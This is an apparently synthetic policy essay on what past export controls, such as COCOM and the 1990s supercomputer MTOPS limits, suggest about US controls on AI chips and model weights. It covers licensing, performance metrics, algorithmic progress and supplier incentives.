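# What past export controls on dual-use technology suggest about controlling AI chips and model weights

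## How export controls work and how to tell whether one has lasted

An export control bars firms from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without their government's permission. Governments use these controls mainly to stop trade from strengthening a rival's military. Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the eighteenth century, and several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to evade the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The United States set up a comprehensive peacetime system in 1949, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Since October 2022 it has used the successor to that system to withhold advanced AI chips from China, and for a time in 2026 it applied the system to AI models as well.

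Export controls are harder to apply to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, than to weapons, which few civilians want. A machine tool that shapes a propeller for a tanker can also shape one for a submarine, so a government that withholds the tool from a foreign navy also gives up sales to civilian shipyards. Some dual-use technology is also diffuse, meaning that people make, sell or understand it in so many places that no single supplier can withhold it. A large civilian market tends to make technology diffuse because it attracts makers in other countries.

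Three bodies recur in this history. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses American exports of dual-use goods and investigates violations. The Reagan administration separated those functions from the department's trade-promotion office in 1985. COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was an informal body that met in Paris from 1949 to 1994. Through it, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed on goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 is COCOM's looser successor, with 42 members and a common list of sensitive goods. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article on COCOM's lessons for controls on China, explains that the arrangement names no target country and that each member makes its own licensing decisions.

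### One export, from order to delivery

Suppose a Californian firm has an order for AI servers from a locally owned data-centre company in Malaysia. The firm starts with the control list, which officially sets out the items that need a licence and their technical limits. Each entry has a number and a stated reason for control, and the firm compares its product's specifications with the limits. If the servers fall within them, the firm then checks the rules for the destination. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that since 19 November 2026 such equipment has needed a licence for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers with American headquarters.

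An unlisted product can also need a licence if it is going to a military user or a weapons programme. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single exporter by private letter, without publishing a rule. Just Security notes that these "is informed" letters often come before a broader published restriction.

The firm then declares who is buying and for what purpose. The buyer's ownership matters as well as its location. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced AI chips wherever it is located, a requirement that dates from November 2023. A Chinese parent would therefore greatly change the application for the Malaysian company.

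BIS has nine days to grant or refuse the application, ask for more information, or pass it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation, and one that doesn't reply is treated as having no objection. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides within 14 days. A dissenting department then has 5 days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which votes within 11. That committee's decision can be appealed to a board of cabinet secretaries, with the same 5-day and 11-day deadlines. These deadlines add up to 85 days, within the legal limit of 90. The board's decision can be appealed to the President, who has no deadline. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the count of days can also pause, for example while the applicant answers a question.

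An exporter can appeal against a refusal on grounds that include foreign availability. American rules recognise foreign availability when a non-US source can actually supply the target with an item of comparable quality, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. A foreign chip half as fast would probably fail this demanding test, as would an equally fast one that hardly anybody can buy. Congress first told the government to weigh foreign availability in 1969, when American firms were complaining that European and Japanese competitors faced looser rules.

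The agency approves most licence applications. In fiscal 2023 it processed nearly 38,000 in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. For 2025, BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* gives about 30,500 applications and an average of 62 days, which the agency presents as comfortably below the 90-day limit. A letter from senators, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, contrasts the 62 days with the earlier 38 and cites reports of applications held indefinitely. Both accounts can be right, since some applications can wait far longer than the average. The delay does little for security in itself, and it also affects exports to allies. In the first half of 2025, semiconductor firms waited an average of 76 days for licences to export to allies such as Canada and Japan.

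Once a shipment moves, customs officers at the port and BIS investigators take over enforcement. In fiscal 2025 BIS recorded 705 detentions of goods and 232 seizures. It also made 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries, with 54 checks made before the goods left and 1,786 afterwards. That is roughly one check for every seventeen licence applications. In a budget request, BIS (2025) put each enforcement officer's load at 26 cases and 19 leads. Each violation carries criminal penalties of up to $1 million and twenty years in prison. But with so few inspections, the system depends mostly on exporters being truthful about their customers and on customers being truthful with exporters.

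Sharing knowledge can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. If the Californian firm shows controlled design files to a Chinese engineer in its own laboratory, this counts as a deemed export to China, and the firm needs the same licence as it would to send the files there. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications in 2019, about 44% of which concerned Chinese nationals. Deemed exports made up about 4% of all the applications it reviewed that year.

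### Why chips became the point of control

AI chips are unusually well suited to export controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave this argument its standard form, but the idea is somewhat older. The paper credits T. Hwang (2018) as among the first to point to computing hardware, and the first US chip rule came sixteen months before the paper. The approach is usually called compute governance, and it means influencing who can build or run powerful AI by controlling the hardware it needs.

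The argument rests on four properties. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, so rules can set specific limits. Finally, very few firms make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. The American company Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

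The concentration of the supply chain is probably the main reason chips can be controlled. Lorries are also easy to see, count and lock, but factories in dozens of countries build them, so an embargo by one government would mostly move the orders elsewhere. The United States can restrict even chips made in Taiwan through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the supply chain could change. They also note that most users rent chips from a cloud provider instead of owning them, so controlling hardware shipments does not by itself control who uses the chips.

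Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, stored in a file. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Sastry and colleagues rate a trained model low for detectability and quantifiability and medium for excludability. They rate it high for concentration, because only tens of organisations work at the frontier. A control on weights therefore has few organisations to cover while the files stay on developers' servers. After a theft or a public release, anyone with a copy could supply it to others.

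### US controls on AI, October 2022 to November 2026

The entries up to August 2025 follow the chronology in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

- October 2022: BIS requires licences to send China the most advanced AI chips and equipment for making them.
- October 2023: BIS adds chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just under the 2022 limits.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, and more chipmaking equipment.
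- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing of chips and a first control on model weights.
- Spring 2025: BIS requires a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will drop the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves H20 sales to China, on terms that give the US government 15% of the proceeds.
- January 2026: BIS moves the more powerful H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review for China, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records.
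- June 2026: The Commerce Department requires a licence for the AI company Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and later withdraws the order.
- November 2026: BIS requires licences for chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights, as Morrison Foerster reports.

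Restrictions on chip sales have both tightened and loosened. In 2025, the H20 went from sale without a licence, to a licence requirement, to approved sale. Any assessment of "the chip controls" therefore has to specify which control and which months it covers.

### Denial, delay and added cost

An export control can deny its target an item, delay the target in getting it, or make the target pay more or settle for something worse. Denial is the hardest of these to achieve. A control is durable, as the term is used here, if it keeps its target clearly later, weaker or paying more than it would otherwise be, for as long as the control is meant to work. A control can meet this standard despite some smuggling.

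Governments have had good reason to settle for delay. In *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, Wallerstein and Snyder trace the reasoning to the early 1950s, when NATO gave up trying to match the Soviet bloc in troops and conventional arms and chose to rely on better weapons. That choice committed the alliance to withholding technology and to producing each new generation before the Soviet bloc had caught up with the last. A delay of a few years was therefore worth having, provided the West used the time to develop the next generation.

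An example with invented figures shows how a control can fail to keep chips from a rival and still delay the rival by years. A rival wants 100,000 AI chips. Without a control, it buys them all in the first year at $30,000 each, for $3 billion. With a control, smugglers bring in 10,000 a year at $60,000 each. From the third year, the rival's own factories add the equivalent of 30,000 a year at $50,000 each.

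| End of year | Smuggled so far | Home-made so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |

Denial starts to fail in the first year and has failed completely by the end of the fourth. But the rival still finishes three years late and pays $5.4 billion, 80% more than it would have without the control. A competitor in the supplier's country that bought 100,000 chips a year would have 400,000 by then.

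If the rival's home production doubles annually, it reaches 60,000 chips in year five and 120,000 in year six, more than the rival originally wanted to buy abroad. By then the control barely limits the rival's supply, and it may have helped the new factories by leaving customers with no other supplier.

The value of three years depends on what happens during them. The International Center for Law and Economics treats this as the central question for AI, because if transformative systems arrive slowly, China may become self-sufficient in chips first, and the controls will have sped that up. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief instead emphasizes cost, arguing that the chip controls are effective even at the current level of smuggling because they make China's AI development much more expensive.

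### The counterfactual problem

The example yields a delay of exactly three years only because it specifies what the rival would have done without the control, which nobody observes in real life. Suppose shortages of electricity and engineers had limited the rival to putting 50,000 chips a year to work. It would then have needed two years even with free trade, so the control would have delayed it by two years, though the observed wait would still have been four.

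It is hard to separate the effect of Cold War export controls from that of the Soviet economy's own weaknesses. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, that controls on Soviet electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. It also cites Philip Hanson's study of Soviet technology acquisition, which concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. But the article suggests that the largest cause of the Soviet lag may have been the Soviet economy, which was bad at developing civilian technology and at absorbing what it got from abroad. The Congressional Research Service attributes the Soviet collapse partly to the controls' success, but offers no argument for this. It seems better to conclude that the controls plausibly added to a gap that would have existed anyway, by an amount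 nobody has measured well.

It is also a mistake to conclude that a control was useless because the target advanced under it, since the target might have advanced faster without it. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* makes this point with solar power and electric cars, where Chinese firms also rose, and warns against judging controls by anecdote when nobody knows what would have happened without them. A control can also change the target's plans. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the restrictions clearly accelerated Beijing's long-standing push for self-reliance. Without the controls, China would therefore have had more foreign chips and less reason to build its own, and it is hard to say where that would have left it by now.

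Comparing controlled with uncontrolled goods in the same country, or the same good before and after a rule changed, can narrow the range, since the wider economy then affects both sides of the comparison. The amount the target was willing to pay is also informative. Around 1980 a Soviet double agent, code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence the Soviet shopping list for Western technology for 1979 to 1981, with the roubles allotted to each item. Wallerstein and Snyder report that much of the American government's published case for tighter controls drew on this list. Such a budget line shows that Moscow wanted an item and could not simply order it, but not how long Moscow would have taken to manage without it.

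## Drawing the line by performance: supercomputers, then AI chips

Governments have mostly set the technical limits for export-controlled computers by speed, which exporters can easily check. But computers improve so fast that a limit aimed at a few special machines can cover office equipment several years later. American officials struggled with this problem for supercomputers between 1992 and 2006 and have faced it again with AI chips since 2022.

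### Supercomputer limits from 1992 to 2002

The old rules used a formula based on a computer's design to rate it in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. This rating was the computer's theoretical maximum speed, which could differ a good deal from its speed on a real program.

Before the 1990s, supercomputer exports were fairly simple to control. The world had only a few supercomputers, American firms made almost all of them, and their ratings were in the low hundreds of MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). The Commerce Department set the licence limit at 195 MTOPS in 1992 and raised it to 1,500 in 1994.

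In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced the single limit with four tiers of countries. Western Europe, Japan and a few others could buy any computer without a licence. Latin America, South Korea and most of South-East Asia could buy machines of up to 10,000 MTOPS. Countries in the fourth tier, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. The third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. The government dropped this distinction in 2000.

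| Year of announcement | Licence limit (MTOPS) | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | General limit |
| 1994 | 1,500 | General limit |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

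Between the 1996 rule and March 2002, when the last increase took effect, the limit rose from 7,000 to 190,000, a factor of about 27. That is nearly five doublings in 74 months, or one every 15 to 16 months on average. But the government left the limit unchanged for three and a half years while computers kept improving, then raised it five times in thirty months.

The last increase closely matched the products on the market. Intel had introduced its Itanium processor, rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them reached 190,000 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a report that the new chip prompted the change.

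By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. If the 1996 limit had still applied, an exporter would have needed a licence to send many models of ordinary office PC to a school in China. Officials clearly had to raise the limit, but it is harder to say how far they could raise it before the control stopped protecting anything.

### When a limit can work

The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned a Stanford University study of exactly this question before the 1996 change. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that supercomputer controls rested on three premises:

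- Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and nobody can solve them properly without one.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
- The computers have features that make effective control possible.

If either of the first two premises is false, the control has no purpose. If the third is false, nobody can enforce it.

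The study derived a range of workable limits from these premises. The bottom of the range is the speed below which governments can't realistically keep a computer from a determined buyer. That speed depends on how small the machines are, how many the makers have sold and through how many channels, and how easily an owner can upgrade one. The study also assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after its release, once a mature market for it exists. The top of the range is the speed at which important military uses begin. A limit above that speed would allow exports of the machines the control is meant to withhold.

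The study put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS for mid-1995. It found a group of military research and development uses starting at about 7,000, and a group of uses in military operations, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, starting at about 10,000. So a limit between 5,000 and 7,000 met all the conditions.

But the authors also expected the bottom of the range to rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On those figures, no enforceable limit would cover the research uses by 1997. A limit between 7,500 and 10,000 could still have covered the operational uses for a while, but by 2000 no enforceable limit would cover those either.

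Once the range closes, a government can keep a limit that it cannot enforce, or raise the limit and give up on controlling the uses below it. A higher limit makes sense only if new, more demanding uses have appeared above it. Goodman and colleagues wanted officials to keep a list of such uses and delete each one when somebody could do it affordably on an uncontrollable machine. They suspected the list would be short, because they thought most national security uses were already possible on uncontrollable computers or would be by 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat one example, the F-22 fighter, whose designers used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS.

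The follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), found controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". The authors identified plenty of important uses but had trouble finding ones that met all the premises: that the use was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue it effectively, and that a controllable level of computing would make a severe difference.

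### GAO's objections and the authors' reply

The 1995 study strongly influenced the administration, and the 1996 limits had a large effect. Approved licences for supercomputers fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997, while recorded exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330, mostly to allies. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published these figures in *Export Controls* (1998), but cautioned that the new limits might not explain all of the change.

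GAO found no empirical evidence for the study's claim that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were beyond control. The study had defined controllability partly by what government and industry were willing to spend on tracking machines, but it never estimated the cost. Its threshold for when a model had sold too many units to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO also objected that the study described only American military uses, although the government had asked what countries of concern could do with the machines.

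GAO officials described the authors' response at a Senate hearing in September 1998, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). The authors thought their theoretical reasoning was sufficient, although they had no data on how many machines of each speed were in use. They were less confident about their definition of "uncontrollable" and admitted that they had not met its terms when applying it to the 4,000 to 5,000 range. Goodman said that the US government did not systematically collect information on foreign uses. The study had recommended that it should.

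William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave a more combative defence at the same hearing. He argued that the market had since confirmed the study's prediction. Firms had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand more between 5,000 and 10,000. His staff had searched the internet and found sellers in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel, offering many machines above 2,000 MTOPS.

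GAO and Reinsch were partly answering different questions. GAO used the legal test of foreign availability, which covers only non-American suppliers. China mostly could not buy freely from them, because American firms dominated the market and Japan and Germany had similar controls. Reinsch asked whether a Chinese weapons laboratory could get a few machines from anyone, including a dealer in second-hand American computers. He thought that "four or five, or maybe ten" would meet many of its needs. His test seems better for a weapons programme.

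One weakness in his evidence is that many of those second-hand machines were abroad because the United States had let its firms sell them there freely. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that American sales helped create foreign availability. The market in 1998 therefore can't show that stricter controls would have failed in 1995, only that to work they would have had to cover sales to close allies, which hardly anybody wanted.

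GAO's complaint about foreign uses was probably the more damaging, because the top of the workable range depends on what the target country needs. A country with a less advanced programme may benefit from much slower computers. In June 1998 the Energy Department concluded that India and Pakistan might now make better use of machines rated between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, because their recent nuclear tests had given them data to work with. It thought personal computers were adequate for the simple designs of a new nuclear state. If Goodman and colleagues were right about what was uncontrollable, there was no workable limit for such programmes even in 1995.

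The government never really settled this. It set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level its own study had found uncontrollable. Officials told GAO that they had wanted to be conservative and had no minutes of the meetings. Four years later, in *Export Controls* (2002), GAO was still asking for more thorough analysis, because the justification for the 190,000 MTOPS limit focused on how widely available the computers were.

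### Clustering and the change of measure in 2006

Buyers can also get around a limit on each machine by clustering, which means linking many ordinary computers with a network and software so that they work on one problem together. Thirty-two desktops from the bottom of the 2004 range, each rated at 6,000 MTOPS, would have a combined theoretical performance of 192,000 MTOPS. That was slightly over the limit for China at the time, although an exporter could ship each desktop without a licence.

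A real cluster performs below this sum because its processors have to exchange results, and the slowest part of the system holds back the rest. The loss is small when a problem splits into independent pieces. Reinsch mentioned a contest in which thousands of linked computers had broken a 56-bit encryption key, a task where each machine can try its own share of the keys. The loss is much greater in a simulation where every part keeps affecting its neighbours. In 1998 the Stanford researchers did not yet think that clustering alone should determine the limits.

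Upgrading created a similar gap, because a buyer could import a computer below the limit and add processors later. Some machines could go from under 2,000 MTOPS to 5,000 or 6,000 this way. Licensing officers could close this gap by rating every machine at its highest possible configuration, but that would not address clusters, in which separate machines are linked to work together. Government agencies gave GAO no evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American machines, but a House committee under Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese users were clustering slower machines.

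By 2001 critics widely agreed that MTOPS should be abandoned. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective in its subtitle, and the Defense Science Board and CSIS also recommended dropping the measure. The critics did not agree on a replacement. CSIS thought a single number could no longer describe a system's performance. Others considered restricting the switches and cables that connect computers, but buyers could get most of that equipment cheaply from other countries. Defenders of MTOPS replied that an imperfect common measure was better than none.

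The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance, in December 2005, and the United States followed in February 2006. The measure counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, the long numbers that scientific simulations use. It also gives more weight to vector processors, which perform one operation on a whole row of numbers at once. The formula multiplies the speed of a vector processor by 0.9 and that of an ordinary processor by 0.3.

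The new American limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", where a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second. Under this weighting, a computer with ordinary processors reached the limit at 2.5 trillion calculations a second, and one with vector processors reached it at about 0.83 trillion. Officials had in effect accepted that they could not control clusters of ordinary parts, and the formula let them stay strict with specialised machines that few firms made.

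GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) criticised the agencies for being unable to document how they had arrived at the 0.75 threshold. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions, and 28 of them would now need no licence. The Defense Department answered that technology changed too fast for it to analyse every possible military use. Officials had kept the limit enforceable by letting it cover less and less. In fiscal 2005 the Commerce Department approved 13 computer licences worth about $4.4 million, out of $46.5 billion in American computer exports.

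### Measuring an AI chip

The United States currently measures AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It performs 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Chips usually run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by bit length keeps TPP roughly the same across number formats.

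The same calculation for three Nvidia chips, using the company's specifications, gives:

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | about 2,000 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | about 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | about 4,800 |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. It has little effect on TPP, but it often determines how fast a chip can run a finished model, because the chip must keep reading the model's weights from memory.

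The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and could connect to other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both thresholds. Within about a month Nvidia was offering China the A800, which had the same processing performance but a connection of 400 gigabytes a second. It later sold a similarly modified version of the more powerful H100 as the H800. BIS had aimed at chips that could work together in large clusters, a sensible lesson from the supercomputer years. But because the rule required both features, a designer could avoid it by weakening one of them, and the slower connection was still fast enough for serious AI training.

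In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more was controlled. It also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a density of 5.92 or more needed a licence if its TPP was at least 1,600.

The rule considers density because a maker could otherwise avoid it by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. Suppose a chip of 800 square millimetres has a TPP of 6,400 and therefore a density of 8. The maker divides it into four chips of 200 square millimetres, each with a TPP of 1,600. Each is below the 4,800 threshold, but the rule still covers them because their density is 8. To escape the rule, the maker would have to make the chips even smaller, and the buyer would have to connect more of them.

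Less strict controls began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, was just outside both limits. Nvidia had cut the processing power severely but left the memory bandwidth at about twice the A100's, so the H20 was poor value for training but rather good at running models. In spring 2025, BIS imposed a licence requirement on the H20 based on its memory and connection speeds, the third time in under three years that BIS had changed what it measured.

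The 2023 limits also reached the consumer market. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300, and Nvidia made a version for China with about 4,700. A gaming card is much less useful than an A100 in a large cluster because it has less memory and no comparable connection to other cards. Still, a limit that catches gaming cards is getting close to the level Goodman and colleagues would have called uncontrollable, since shops sell them worldwide.

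### The January 2026 rule

According to JD Supra, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented President Trump's decision, announced on 8 December 2025, to allow H200 sales in exchange for a 25% fee. Exports to China are eligible for case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Applications for more powerful chips still face a presumption of refusal.

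The new ceiling is well above the H200 and only just above AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. As with the Itanium server in 2002, officials seem to have chosen the numbers to fit existing products. The ceiling is about 4.4 times the October 2022 limit of 4,800. If it counts as the new practical limit, the limit has doubled roughly every 18 months, not much slower than for supercomputers. The comparison is loose, because BIS can still refuse a licence for chips below the ceiling. The supercomputer limits rose mainly because officials thought slower machines could no longer be controlled, but BIS does not argue that about the H200. It justifies the change by the security benefits of American leadership in AI.

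The rule attaches several conditions to a sale:

- The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test every shipment there before export. It may test a sample that it has chosen from the batch. It must have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee.
- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
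- The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States.

Any performance limit requires someone to confirm the numbers, and the testing condition provides for that. A laboratory can check that a chip is no faster than its maker declared, but it can't tell how many chips the buyer will connect or what for. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, so a chip that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial.

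The volume cap is a larger departure from the supercomputer rules, which limited the speed of each machine but let civilian buyers purchase any number of machines below that limit. If American customers have received a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send up to 500,000 to China, with a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries a total of 790 million TPP each through 2027, a tenth as much.

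The cap has other weaknesses. It is a proportion of American sales, so it grows with them. It counts shipments since the product's launch, which favours an older chip that Americans have already bought in large numbers. And it applies to each product separately, so a second eligible chip brings a second allowance.

### Better algorithms lower the top of the range

The range for supercomputers closed mostly because its lower end rose as ordinary machines got faster. For AI, the upper end is also falling, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing, through improvements in model design, training data and training methods that don't require new chips.

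In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly the computing needed to reach a given level of performance fell. They found that it halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. The rate may well have changed since.

Suppose a model with some worrying ability takes 20,000 A100s three months to train today. If the compute needed halves every eight months, the same job would need 2,500 A100s in two years. If it halves every five months, the job would need about 720, and if every fourteen months, about 6,100. If the developer also moves from A100s to H200s, each with 3.2 times the TPP, the central estimate falls to roughly 790 chips.

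A limit based on the computing power an ability needs today will therefore soon be out of date, even if chips don't improve and none are smuggled. The top of the range in the supercomputer studies did not move as quickly, although the studies recommended reviewing both ends every year.

Chip controls can still be useful as algorithms improve, because a developer with ten times as many chips can use the same improvements to train a better model. The controls may therefore keep a rival behind the current frontier even if they fail to stop it from reaching last year's abilities.

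### Why quantity matters more for AI

Supercomputers differ from AI chips in this respect. Many of the weapons calculations that worried officials in the 1990s needed a certain amount of computing power and gained less from having more. A laboratory could do them with one adequate machine, which is why Reinsch thought ten machines might be enough, so a cap on the number of machines would have had to be almost zero to have much effect.

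Frontier AI has so far had no such point at which computing power is enough. Developers get better models by using more computing in training, and they need still more to run the models for many users or to test research ideas. A million chips are much more useful than ten thousand of the same kind, so a limit on total quantity can hold back even a rival that has some of the best chips.

If buyers can have as many chips as they want, a limit on each chip mainly raises their costs rather than capping their total processing power. By TPP, 6.7 H20s equal one H200, so a million H20s would match about 150,000 H200s. An H20 draws up to 400 watts and an H200 up to 700, so the H20s would use nearly four times as much electricity for the same processing. They would also need more networking and space. For running models, the H20's fast memory offsets some of this extra cost.

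A cap in the hundreds of thousands of chips will not prevent dangerous uses of AI that need only a modest number, such as running an existing model to help with a cyberattack. The supercomputer experience still applies fairly directly to these uses, since ten smuggled supercomputers might have been enough for a weapons laboratory. When the aim is to stay ahead in training and running the most capable models, controls can work despite much more smuggling, because a developer with ten thousand smuggled chips would still be far behind a competitor with a million.

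## Keeping governments and firms committed

Limiting the speed of computers that American firms can export does little good if the buyer can order a similar machine from Japan or West Germany. Every government whose firms make the item has to enforce roughly the same limit, but each can profit by being the only one that doesn't. COCOM kept its members cooperating for more than four decades without any legal power over them.

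### How COCOM took decisions

COCOM had no founding treaty. A British minister told Parliament that it was an "informal understanding" whose terms stopped members from disclosing exactly which countries it covered (Hansard, 1978). West German officials told the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that COCOM would probably collapse if national parliaments had to approve it, because other members, notably France, would refuse to acknowledge it publicly (*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, 1979).

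The members kept separate lists of munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which contained dual-use goods such as computers and jet engines. Members embargoed some of these goods and sold others only up to a fixed quantity. They could sell the rest if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

Every decision had to be unanimous, so any member could block an addition to the lists, a removal from them, or a sale. The original embargo list drew heavily on the American one, so unanimity gave Washington a veto over any weakening of it, as a 1979 GAO review pointed out. A government could still override the others by declaring a sale to be in its national interest, but governments did this only about twelve times in thirty years. More often they kept awkward cases away from the committee. Britain, for example, approached other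 governments directly when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception. Representatives met every week in Paris to consider these requests. They were supposed to decide within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension if they couldn't.

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn or pending |
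|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 125 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 130 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 137 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 220 |

*Hard Then, Harder Now* says that COCOM granted thousands of exceptions a year in the 1970s. These figures suggest a lower rate of 800 to 1,700 a year, which adds up to thousands over the decade. COCOM refused fewer than 2% of the requests made in these four years.

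The refusal rate makes COCOM look more lenient than it was. In 1976 members requested exceptions worth $446 million, and COCOM approved $162 million, or 36%. Governments withdrew requests worth another $187 million, probably in some cases because they expected an objection. In 1977 the approved share by value rose to about two-thirds.

The United States was both COCOM's strictest member and the largest applicant for exceptions to its controls. It objected in 30 of the 31 cases that COCOM refused in 1977, yet American exporters received 48% of the exceptions approved between 1971 and 1978. They led the world in computers, which made up most of the value of approved exceptions by the mid-1970s. Some other members suspected the United States of holding up their sales to help American firms.

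GAO thought the delays were mostly bureaucratic. In a sample of 45 requests, the United States postponed its decision by 36 days on average, while the slowest other member in each case averaged less than one day. Requests that also needed an American re-export licence, because the product contained American parts or technology, took an average of 189 days, compared with 57 for the rest. No other COCOM member required such licences. Some European and Japanese firms were already looking for substitutes for American parts to avoid the wait.

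### Why each supplier is tempted to sell

Suppose countries A and B each have one firm that makes a machine a rival wants. The rival will buy 100 machines a year, at a profit to the seller of $1 million each. If both firms sell, they split the order. Each country also puts the yearly harm to its own security at $80 million if the rival gets the machines, whoever supplies them. The results, in millions of dollars a year, are:

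| | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −80; B: +20 |
| **A sells** | A: +20; B: −80 | A: −30; B: −30 |

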